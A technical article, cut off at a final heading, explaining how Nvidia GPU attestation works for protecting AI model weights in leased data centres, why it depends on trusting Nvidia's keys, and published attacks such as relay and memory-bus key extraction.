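# GPU attestation and the problem of trusting the chipmaker's keys

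## What attestation is and why the chipmaker stands at its root

An attestation is a statement that a computing device signs about its identity and the firmware and settings it is running. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Someone far away can check the statement before sending the device anything secret. The technique is older than the current AI industry but is important to it now, because the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run large models often sit in buildings the model's owner doesn't own. Most of those GPUs come from Nvidia.

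Suppose an AI lab leases 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in a data centre it does not own and wants to run its best model there. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it can do, arrive encrypted. The lab keeps the decryption key on a key server on its own premises, which releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. If this works, the data centre's staff can install, reboot and repair the machines without being able to copy the model.

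The weights need this protection because a thief who has them needs little else. The research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that weights condense all the computing power, data and know-how that went into training, while running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Key servers of this kind already exist. Nvidia tells its customers how to set up Trustee, a program that holds secrets and releases them only to machines whose evidence satisfies the customer's policy.

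### Signatures, hashes, certificates and nonces

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, *sk*, secret and shares the public key, *pk*, with anyone. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then check the signature by running Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. There is no practical way to produce a valid *s* without *sk*, and changing even one character of *m* makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of *sk* signed exactly this message, but not who or what that holder is.

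A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 384 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and finding two different files that give the same string is infeasible. A device can therefore report on its firmware by sending a hash of it, called a measurement. To check the measurement, the recipient needs a list of reference values, which are the measurements that good firmware would give.

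A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority (CA) that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. Checking it requires the CA's public key, which may itself come with a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up to a root CA, which signs its own. A self-signed certificate proves nothing, since anybody can make one, so the checker must already have the root key from some other source. With this arrangement, the lab's key server can store one root key instead of 10,000 device keys, and a replacement GPU works on the day it arrives.

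The remaining problem is replay. The data centre's operator could record a passing report on Monday, load altered firmware on Tuesday, and answer the key server with Monday's report, whose signature is still valid. To prevent this, the key server sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the device must include in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the device signed the report after the nonce was generated. It does not show when the device took the measurements, which may have been at start-up, long before the key server's request, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*.

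In the example, then, the exchange runs as follows.

1. A machine in the data centre asks for the key, and the key server sends it a nonce.
2. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce and its measurements. The machine returns the report together with the GPU's certificates.
3. A program called the verifier follows the certificates up to the root key, then uses the lowest certificate to check the signature on the report.
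4. The verifier compares the nonce with the one the key server sent, and the measurements with the reference values.
5. If everything matches, the key server releases the key.

The last step is easy to overlook. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes many of the standards for such hardware, points out that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs its results where nobody looks. Something has to depend on the result, and in this case the key does.

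### Keeping the operator out of the memory

None of this would help if the operator could wait for the key to arrive and then read it out of memory. That is not hard on an ordinary server, where prompts, generated text and weights sit unencrypted in the host's memory and on the links between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them there: the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines on a shared server), the host's operating system, another tenant, or a person with physical access.

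Confidential computing uses hardware to shut these parties out. On the processor side, it relies on a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never gets. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV.

The GPU needs different treatment because it must hold the weights unencrypted while it computes on them. Much of Nvidia's solution is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it by experiment in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Nvidia sets aside a region of GPU memory that the host cannot reach. A firewall blocks the host from reading it over the PCIe link, which connects the processor and GPU, and data travelling between the region and the confidential virtual machine is encrypted on that link. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. To test this, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register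 space of an H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation, four bytes at a time, as a hostile host might. Turning protection on reduced the share of locations that returned non-zero values from 7.94% to 0.02%. That still left 1,042 readable locations, and Nvidia has not published an account of what each one does.

The H100 blocks access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it, and it doesn't protect traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's chip-to-chip connection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's threat model excludes attacks in which someone opens the chip's package and probes it.

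The slowdown from this protection is no longer much of an obstacle. On Blackwell B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% when running well-configured models and 10–13% when training across eight GPUs. They assumed the protection was strong and did not test it. Availability is less consistent. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, observe that ordinary tenants cannot obtain the vendor's attestation on many rented accelerators. The lab in the example has leased machines that provide it.

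A GPU in this mode needs a confidential virtual machine to communicate with, and an attacker who breaks into that machine gets the privileges to configure the GPU. The lab therefore has to check two attestations, one that leads back to Intel or AMD and one to Nvidia.

### Five roles and one company

Engineers have a common vocabulary for attestation. In January 2023 the IETF, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334. It separates attestation into roles, and these five matter here.

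| Role | Task | Who fills it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence | The leased machine, with its GPU |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and reports the result | Nvidia's online service, or a program the lab runs |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The lab's key server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign honestly | Nvidia, through the certificate for each GPU's key |
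| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements a good device should show | Nvidia, through signed files |

Nvidia holds the last two roles because it makes the chips and writes the firmware. Anyone can in principle be the verifier, but Nvidia tends to fill that role too. It runs the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), and Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service presents it as a way for customers to avoid needing their own attestation infrastructure. The instructions for Trustee connect it to NRAS. Intel also has a verification service, but in its design for machines with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, NRAS checks the GPU. A lab that doesn't want to depend on NRAS can run a local verifier, but according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, this verifier compares the evidence with the same reference values from Nvidia.

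Birkholz and colleagues expect one entity to take several roles, and they give the combination of endorser and reference value provider as an example. With an Nvidia GPU, one company can fill three of the five roles in the diagram, so those roles may not provide independent checks on one another. The lab remains the relying party and can make its policy as strict as it likes, but it still has to apply that policy to facts that Nvidia supplied.

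One use case in the same document resembles the running example. A manufacturer sells devices that contain a machine-learning model and wants to stop customers from extracting it, so its own service checks each device before releasing the model or its key. The manufacturer owns the secret and so has to trust only itself, whereas the lab in the running example has to trust a third party, Nvidia, to protect its secret.

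### Why somebody has to vouch for the key

The lab needs the endorser because, without one, the operator could write a program that imitates a GPU. The program would generate a key pair, which takes an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second. It would then copy the correct measurements from Nvidia's published files, add the key server's nonce and sign the report. The signature would verify, the nonce would be fresh and the measurements would match, so the lab couldn't use these checks to tell the report from a real one. The operator could read everything the lab sent in reply.

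The two reports differ in whether the private key exists only inside a chip that guards it and measures its firmware accurately. No message signed with the key can establish this physical fact, because the imitation could send the same message. The lab has to take the word of someone who knows how the key got into the chip. For a GPU, this is ordinarily the manufacturer, which certifies each chip's key during production. Birkholz and colleagues call this certificate an endorsement.

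They also describe a way to shorten the chain, in which a verifier stores the public keys of particular devices and trusts those directly. But the verifier first needs a reason to trust the keys, either from an endorser or from a security analysis of the specific device, so the same problem arises earlier. An owner can also act as endorser for its own machines, which suits a company that keeps its hardware on its own premises better than a tenant who has never handled the chips.

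The manufacturer's endorsement is also broader than the lab wants. It covers every genuine GPU of that make, wherever it is, so the key server needs its own list of the devices the lab leased.

Trust in attestation therefore depends on how keys get into chips and who can sign certificates for them. Birkholz and colleagues write that an attacker who compromises the manufacturing process that provisions the keys can forge evidence. If the factory generates keys outside the chip, it has to protect them on the way in, usually with other keys that someone also had to install securely. If the chip generates its own key, the private half never leaves the chip, but the factory must still make sure that the public key it certifies came from the chip and not from an intruder.

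### The adversary

Trusting Nvidia's certificates is an easy choice when the attacker is a dishonest technician or a criminal gang that has broken into the data centre's network, but a harder one when the attacker is a state. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to sort attackers into five categories of capability, and defined five security levels for AI developers. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the top category.

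In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn that level into requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that wants AI labs to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. They describe the adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spending years and up to $1 billion, backed by a state's infrastructure and access built up over decades. They list supply chain compromise among its attack routes. Such an adversary might steal a chipmaker's keys, or compel the chipmaker to use them on its behalf. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, holds that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against such an operation.

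Much of the draft concerns buildings, staff and networks, including a network with no outside connections, shielded rooms and vetted personnel who enter in pairs. A tenant in an ordinary commercial data centre would meet few of these requirements. The draft's adversary and its requirements for the chips do carry over to the running example.

Thiergart and colleagues want every accelerator (their term for GPUs and other AI chips) to contain an identity key that the manufacturer puts in hardware storage the host cannot read. Each accelerator should attest its identity and firmware to remote parties. Accelerators should also authenticate one another without the host's help before exchanging data, and encrypt the links between them. The accelerator, not the host, must control which parts of its memory the host can read. Tamper protection must cover the compute cores and the memory, where data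 is unencrypted. Only signed code may run, including the small programs that carry out a model's individual operations. Since nobody can add these features to a finished chip, buyers should write them into contracts while the chip is still being designed, then test a sample of chips on delivery.

Nvidia's products fall short in several ways. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor's confidential virtual machine, whereas the draft wants the GPU to control both. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which a state with years and a billion dollars to spend would surely consider. Current accelerators also have no defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines individually permitted operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the need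 to trust the processor. The list of gaps may already be out of date, since Nvidia now has a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, in full production.

The draft comes close to requiring dependence on the chipmaker's keys, and does not count it among the gaps. Accelerators must accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and must check it with keys that the manufacturer embedded. For traffic between two sites, the draft requires two encryptors in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw or a compromise at one supplier does not expose the traffic. For accelerators, it gives general advice to diversify suppliers where feasible, but does not require a second signature on the firmware or a second party to vouch for the device. Thiergart and colleagues justify the firmware rule by noting that an attacker who can alter firmware can switch off memory isolation, attestation and the encrypted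 data paths. A state that holds the manufacturer's signing key can do all of that with firmware that passes the required check.

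## How an Nvidia GPU signs a report and how the report is checked

The fullest account of how an H100 attests is a reconstruction by Gu and colleagues. They modified the open-source part of Nvidia's driver to record its exchanges with the chip, and intercepted the certificates and reports on their way to Nvidia's verification software. They could not observe what happens inside the chip, so they pieced that together from patents, a conference talk and an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's developer forum. Their account of the certificates and the check is therefore based mostly on observation, but parts of what they say about the boot sequence and the keys are inference.

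### The key in the fuses

Every H100 has its own device identity key, a 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair. Nvidia burns the private half into the chip's fuses, tiny elements that the factory sets permanently, and keeps the public half to make the device's certificate. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (2023), a talk by Rogers of Nvidia and Delignat-Lavaud of Microsoft, the public key is stored in a small memory chip beside the GPU, and the driver builds the device certificate from it.

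These accounts don't make clear whether the chip generates the private key itself or a machine in the factory writes it into the fuses. Nvidia's phrase "burned into the fuses" could describe either. If a machine writes the key, a copy exists outside the chip, at least briefly, and anyone with a copy could sign as that GPU without having the GPU. Nvidia doesn't state whether it keeps or destroys copies. The only key it mentions keeping is the public one, which may hint that it discards the private one, but this is weak evidence.

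Other designers are more open about this step. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, code in the chip's read-only memory generates the certificate request from a seed that the fuse controller supplies. An outside CA should then sign the request with a key kept in a hardware security module on an isolated manufacturing network. A buyer can read this procedure and ask a factory whether it complies.

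A buyer of the H100 could start with its government validation documents. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the chip passed FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, at Level 2. Each validated module has a public security policy, which normally covers how keys are generated or entered. But the policy describes only the module, so it would be a poor guide to what copies of the keys the factory keeps.

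### Starting the firmware in sequence

Besides its compute cores, the GPU contains several small processors that manage it. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the main control software. The Secure Processor (SEC2) does jobs specific to confidential computing, such as wiping memory before the next tenant uses the GPU.

When the power comes on, the FSP runs code from read-only memory inside the chip, which nobody can change after manufacture. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware. On those boards, the internal and external checks must both pass.

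The rest of the sequence on an H100 runs as follows.

1. The Nvidia driver takes two pieces of firmware out of its own package and places them in ordinary memory. One is a small loader and the other is the large control program for the GSP.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, a hash of it, a signature and an RSA public key.
3. The FSP copies the loader into the chip and checks the signature. If the check fails, the loader doesn't run.
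4. The loader copies the control program into GPU memory, checks it in the same spirit and starts it on the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues have this step only from the forum post, because it happens entirely inside the chip.

In step 2, the driver supplies both the public key and the signature. An attacker could replace both, so the FSP must check the public key against something it already holds, presumably a hash in its fuses or read-only memory.

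According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU therefore runs only firmware that Nvidia signed, and hardware prevents anyone from changing the firmware between loading and the next reset. An old version with a known vulnerability would still pass the signature check, because Nvidia signed it too, but Nvidia can block old versions with fuses that record revoked firmware. The lab in the running example would still want to know which version is running, and the GPU also takes measurements as it boots for this purpose.

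Once the GSP is running, it and the driver agree on a shared secret through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. They derive 44 session keys from this secret: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU. These keys protect data on the PCIe link and are not used to sign reports.

### Deriving the attestation key

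The GPU does not sign its reports with the device identity key. It makes a second key pair, the attestation key, by mixing a secret from its fuses with measurements of particular pieces of firmware. If *u* is the secret and *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are the measurements, then

*seed* = KDF(*u*, *m*₁ ‖ *m*₂ ‖ … ‖ *m*ₖ)

(*a*, *A*) = KeyGen(*seed*)

Here ‖ means joining strings end to end, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a string that looks random to anyone who doesn't know *u*. The private attestation key is *a* and the public key is *A*. Gu and colleagues describe the derivation in words, and this is a generic way to write it. They do not say which function is used, exactly which firmware goes into it, or whether *u* is the device identity key or a separate value.

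The same chip with the same firmware gets the same attestation key at every boot. If even one bit of the measured firmware changes, the key changes. Someone who runs altered firmware on the GPU therefore can't reproduce the old key without extracting *u*.

A new key needs a new certificate, and the GPU makes that itself. If *d* is the private device identity key and *f* is an identifier for the firmware, the certificate contains *A*, *f* and the signature

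Sign(*d*, *A* ‖ *f*)

The report then carries a signature by the attestation key over the nonce *n*, the list of measurements *M* and some metadata *o*:

Sign(*a*, *n* ‖ *M* ‖ *o*)

Nvidia certifies the device identity key once, during production, and the chip does any later certifying itself. Nvidia therefore does not have to certify a GPU again after each firmware update.

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar scheme more fully for BlueField-3, a data-centre networking processor. The factory installs a device certificate in write-protected memory, and the chip generates two more certificates at each boot. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The H100 appears to work the same way but to generate only one certificate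 at each boot.

It is unclear which processor on the H100 signs the report. Gu and colleagues point out that the FSP signs it according to the 2023 talk, but SEC2 signs it according to Nvidia's patents, which describe SEC2 as the only processor able to read the identity key. Rogers gave the talk and is the first inventor on the patents. Gu and colleagues also tie the device identity certificate to the GSP's read-only boot code. They suspect that Nvidia moved functions between processors as its designs changed. According to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 started the boot chain on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and the FSP starts it now, which supports their suspicion.

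Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, since both lie inside the trusted boundary. That is right for the lab's key server, because the lab has to trust all of this firmware anyway. The choice would matter more to someone auditing the chip, because a bug in whichever processor can read the identity key could leak it.

### Five certificates and their keys

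A verifier gets five certificates for each GPU. Gu and colleagues retrieved the device identity and attestation certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver.

| Certificate | Key that signs it | Holder of the private key it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own key | Nvidia |
| Model | Root key | Nvidia |
| Provisioner | Model key | Nvidia |
| Device identity | Provisioner key | The GPU, in its fuses |
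| Attestation | Device identity key | The GPU, which derives it at boot |

Since anyone can make a self-signed root, the verifier replaces the one that the driver sends with its own stored copy.

Where Nvidia keeps the three upper keys is harder to establish. Its most detailed description concerns another product, the TPMs in its switch trays. A TPM is a small security chip that stores keys and signs measurements, and a switch tray is the part of a rack that connects the GPUs to one another. Nvidia (2026) sets out four levels for these TPMs:

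- Level 1 is the Nvidia Identity Root CA, which an internal service stores and manages.
- Level 2 is an intermediate CA for TPM identities, at Nvidia's headquarters.
- Level 3 is a CA that certifies individual devices where they are provisioned. It has multiple instances, at the manufacturing facilities.
- Level 4 is the key inside each TPM that signs its attestations.

The GPU chain has the same structure, with a root, a product-level CA and a provisioner that certifies individual devices. The provisioner's key may well be kept in factories too, but this is a guess from the names. If the guess is correct, some of the keys that can certify a new GPU identity are outside headquarters, and a thief would not need the root key to create such an identity.

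Nvidia calls its certificate system for devices Nvidia Device Identity Services and publishes some of the certificates. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a root, one Level 2 certificate and four Level 3 certificates for "VR NVL" switch trays, where VR presumably stands for Vera Rubin. The Level 3 certificates are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, so there may be unlisted ones. Anyone can compare the published fingerprints with the certificates a device presents. A match confirms that the certificate is the one Nvidia published, but doesn't show how well Nvidia guards the key.

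In a switch tray, the TPM's manufacturer, rather than Nvidia, certifies a separate key that Nvidia uses to prove ownership of the TPM. The GPU's chain contains only Nvidia certificates. The external roots of trust on Nvidia's boards also have certificates that lead to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia does not support other companies' alternatives (Nvidia, 2025). BlueField-3, by contrast, has extra slots for customers' own certificate chains.

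### What the report contains

The report consists of 64 measurement records and a block of metadata, all signed with the attestation key. Each record contains the measurement's format, its size and a hash. The metadata identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board. The verifier needs both identifiers to fetch the right reference values.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud sort the measured items into groups, of which these are the main ones.

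| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hardware settings from manufacture | Fuses for debugging, firmware revocation and confidential computing |
| Firmware from flash memory | Signatures of the loaded firmware, tables of start-up data |
| Firmware that the driver loads | Code for the security processors |
| Settings from boot | PCIe firewall, state of the debug interfaces |
| Settings from running software | Production or development policy, separation between tenants |
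| Readable information | GPU model, software versions, event log |

Some of these stay the same for a whole session and others can change after boot, so the tenant can request a new report at any time. The report also records which of three modes the GPU is in: confidential computing on, confidential computing off, or a development mode for measuring performance. The host sets the mode, so without the report a tenant would have to trust the operator's claim that the protections were on.

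The "driver" label on some measurements has caused confusion. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer said the measurements still matched after they loaded a modified Nvidia kernel driver. The answer was that these measurements cover the GPU firmware that the driver loads. Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver itself, which runs on the processor inside the confidential virtual machine. Since the driver negotiates the session keys, the lab has to check it through the processor's attestation.

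Measurements can also fail to match on a machine that nobody has tampered with. Hopper GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, and the repair alters the hardware configuration that the GPU measures. Nvidia warned customers that driver versions before 550.127.05 did not recognise the change, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation. Such failures are not a security flaw in themselves, but they give staff a reason to ignore failed checks, and that habit would help an attacker whose altered firmware caused a later failure.

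### Checking the report step by step

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every result that a verifier produces. Together with the observations of Gu and colleagues, it gives the following procedure.

1. The verifier obtains a nonce, 32 bytes long in the format Nvidia uses, which will go to the GPU with the request for a report.
2. The verifier collects the certificate chain, substitutes its own root certificate and checks each signature and expiry date.
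3. It asks Nvidia's OCSP service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
4. It obtains the report and checks the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. The nonce in the report must equal the one it sent, and the firmware identifier in the certificate must match the report.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS identifiers from the report and fetches one reference file for each from Nvidia's RIM service. Nvidia signs these files under a separate certificate chain with its own root, of which the verifier also keeps a copy. The verifier checks the format, signature, certificates and version of each file, with further revocation checks for the certificates.
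6. It compares the measurements with the reference values.
7. It returns an overall pass or fail, along with the individual results.

The comparison in step 6 is simple to write down. Each reference file applies to certain positions among the 64 records, and the verifier makes sure that the two files never claim the same position. Let *M*[*i*] be the measurement at position *i* and *R*[*i*] the set of values that Nvidia allows there. The comparison succeeds if

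*M*[*i*] ∈ *R*[*i*] for every position *i* that the files cover.

*R*[*i*] is a set because more than one value can be legitimate. If there is a single mismatch, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If the check passes, software in the confidential virtual machine can switch the GPU to "ready". The GPU does not accept the tenant's programs until that happens.

A relying party should check both the overall result and the individual results, which include the GPU's model and unique identifier, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. The key server in the running example must compare the identifier with its list of leased GPUs.

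### How Nvidia withdraws a certificate

In a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs from Intel (2026), the device certificates expire on 31 December 9999, which for practical purposes means never. The certificates for the reference files expire in late 2027. If someone extracts a GPU's private key, its certificate therefore won't expire soon enough to help, and the verifier depends on the revocation check to detect the problem.

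The OCSP service returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. In a sample in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the response is valid for one day. An Nvidia responder signs the response with a key certified by the same CA that issued the certificate being checked. This is normal for OCSP, but it makes Nvidia the only source on whether its own certificates are still good. The responder's certificate is valid for three years and has a flag that exempts it from revocation checks.

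The sample command leaves out the nonce, so an attacker who controls the network could replay a "good" response from before Nvidia revoked the certificate. Nvidia's verification software prevents this by checking a nonce in the OCSP response as well as the one in the GPU's report. If Nvidia has only put a certificate on hold, the result includes a warning, which the relying party's policy should handle explicitly.

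### Four ways to run the check

The lab can leave the check to Nvidia, run it inside the leased machine, run it on its own premises or go through Intel. These options differ in where the comparison happens and how often Nvidia must be reachable.

| Option | Where the comparison takes place | Nvidia services it needs | Nvidia keys it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | Nvidia's cloud | NRAS, RIM and OCSP | Device, RIM and OCSP keys, plus the key that signs NRAS results |
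| Local verifier | The confidential virtual machine | RIM and OCSP | Device, RIM and OCSP keys |
| Trust Outpost | The customer's premises | RIM and OCSP, through a local cache | Device, RIM and OCSP keys |
| Intel Trust Authority | NRAS, or a verifier that Intel's service runs | NRAS, or RIM and OCSP only | The same as for NRAS or the local verifier |

All four also rely on the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware, because that firmware produces the measurements and a verifier has no other evidence.

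With NRAS, the leased machine sends its evidence to Nvidia and gets back a signed token. The lab's key server checks Nvidia's signature on the token and doesn't need to examine the GPU's report. Nvidia runs the service in an attested enclave, which protects the verifier too. The service collects the sender's IP address and each GPU's certificates and identifier, so Nvidia can learn which of its chips are attesting and from where.

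The local verifier described in Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* does the comparison on the leased machine, so the lab doesn't have to trust the NRAS signing key. However, the verifier runs in the same virtual machine as the driver that supplies its evidence. The lab's key server therefore has to confirm, through the processor's attestation, that nobody has replaced the verifier with a program that always reports success.

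Trust Outpost suits sites with no outside connection, such as the ones in the draft SL5 standard. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the RIM and OCSP data. Subscribers get it as a container with a bundle of source code, as Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* describes. They can inspect that code, but they need an agreement with Nvidia to get Trust Outpost, and fresh data still has to come from Nvidia. If Nvidia revokes a GPU's certificate, a site will keep accepting that GPU until its data is updated.

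Nvidia's template for running proprietary models, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, also allows a local cache. The template limits the machine's outgoing connections to the key server, the store of software images, and either Nvidia's online service or the cache.

By default, Intel Trust Authority combines its own result for the processor and the NRAS result for the GPU in one token. Intel doesn't check the GPU itself, so it calls the two verifiers independent only in the sense that different companies run them. If NRAS doesn't respond, Intel issues no token. Intel can reduce its dependence on NRAS by using a local Nvidia verifier alongside its own service, but the local verifier still gets its reference files and revocation status from Nvidia. One request covers up to eight GPUs, so the lab would need at least 1,250 requests to check its 10,000 GPUs.

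Users also depend on Nvidia's licensing terms. Anyone without an enterprise licence may use its attestation services only for development, and a company needs a commercial licence before offering them as part of a paid service.

### What "Most Secure" means

In its documentation for the NRAS option, titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, Nvidia says NRAS offers the "highest level of security and operational simplicity" because Nvidia's cloud services carry out the full verification.

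There is a reasonable case for this label because a verifier in Nvidia's cloud is out of reach of the data centre's staff, runs in a protected environment and uses current reference values. In its overview of the H100, Nvidia says that local verification can rely on outdated revocation data or a compromised verifier. A customer who has little security expertise and worries mainly about the cloud operator is probably better off using NRAS than a poorly maintained verifier of its own.

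But the ranking assumes that Nvidia is trustworthy. For a lab that worries that a state has infiltrated Nvidia, NRAS is the riskiest option, because whoever controls its signing key can issue a passing token without any GPU or report behind it. A lab that runs its own verifier avoids that risk but remains exposed to false device certificates, false reference values and malicious firmware with a valid signature, so the gain is modest. The best choice for such a lab is probably a verifier on its own premises, next to the key server, with recent data from Nvidia. This keeps the checking program away from both Nvidia's staff and the data centre's.

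### Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell mostly changes how data reaches the GPU, rather than who vouches for the GPU. Hopper GPUs cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory, so the driver encrypts data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer for the GPU to read. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an alternative for Blackwell that encrypts the PCIe link itself and lets the GPU use the virtual machine's memory directly. This requires a compatible processor, firmware and drivers.

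Direct access would change the order of attestation. The host would start it, and a trusted component on the processor side would check the GPU's identity and measurements before passing the evidence to the confidential virtual machine for a final decision. Intel or AMD would then have a part in admitting the GPU. The measurements would still have to match a reference manifest, so this would add a check without providing an independent source of information about the GPU.

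Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still supported only bounce buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. Nvidia's confidential mode for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, also uses a bounce buffer, but on that card Nvidia encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips.

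Accounts of how Blackwell boots differ. Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver that suggests SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell in place of the FSP. The Linux kernel documentation gives one boot sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, in which the FSP is in control and SEC2 has no role. Both could be right if the sequence varies between products. Intel's sample for Blackwell has the same results for the certificate chain, nonce, firmware identifier and reference files as Nvidia lists for Hopper, so the check looks the same from outside.

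Much less is public about Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running confidential workloads, said in May 2026 that Nvidia's confidential computing was available on Hopper and Blackwell and would come to Rubin later. One clue about the new systems is that the certificate chain for the "VR NVL" switch trays also starts with an Nvidia root.

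## What a valid report proves and what it leaves open

We assume for now that Nvidia is honest and that nobody else has its keys. If the lab's key server sends a nonce to a leased machine, and the report that comes back passes every check, four things follow.

1. Someone with a private attestation key signed the nonce and the measurements together.
2. That attestation key has a certificate from a device identity key, which in turn has a certificate from Nvidia.
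3. The signing happened after the key server generated the nonce.
4. The measurements match values that Nvidia published.

A valid report proves that a genuine GPU signed it only if the private keys have stayed inside the chip. If they have, the lab knows that a genuine Nvidia GPU somewhere is running Nvidia's firmware with the reported settings. The report alone doesn't support the further conclusions people often draw: that the GPU is the one attached to their virtual machine, that it sits in the building they pay for, that it runs their model, that its firmware has no flaws, and that the chip has no hidden functions.

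### A report from the wrong GPU

In the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, nothing in the signed report identifies the virtual machine that uses the GPU. A dishonest host could therefore carry out a relay attack by forwarding the lab's nonce to a GPU in another building and returning that GPU's report. The nonce would still be fresh, because the host only passes it on.

Software inside the confidential virtual machine has to ensure that the report comes from the GPU the machine actually uses. The driver sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, and a program in the same machine requests the GPU's report. If the processor's attestation shows that this software is unaltered, the lab can expect the report to come from that GPU. The lab's evidence about which GPU it has is therefore no better than its evidence about the processor.

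Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* how cheaply an attacker can forge the processor's half. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine.) They built a device that sits on the connection between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Theirs cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, and they assembled it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

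The attack exploits how Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out what they stand for. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract a certification key from a fully updated Intel machine with the best status Intel's attestation can give. They could then sign processor reports for software that ran with no protection.

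Researchers also presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They targeted dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in Intel's confidential virtual machines. Two applications built on dstack, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected. The attack did not require extracting an Nvidia key or tampering with an Nvidia GPU.

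An attacker who extracts one key can thus sign reports that describe any machine running any software. This takes physical access to only one processor, which could be in a server bought for the purpose. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, the team forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at the highest trust level. A relying party that checked the measurements would have rejected that report, but a forger could get past this check by copying the expected measurements.

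Better protection for the attestation keys would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also read an application's own private key directly from protected memory. They extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors too, despite a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software. In the running example, the key that decrypts the model would pass through this kind of memory.

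### Physical attacks and the vendors' reply

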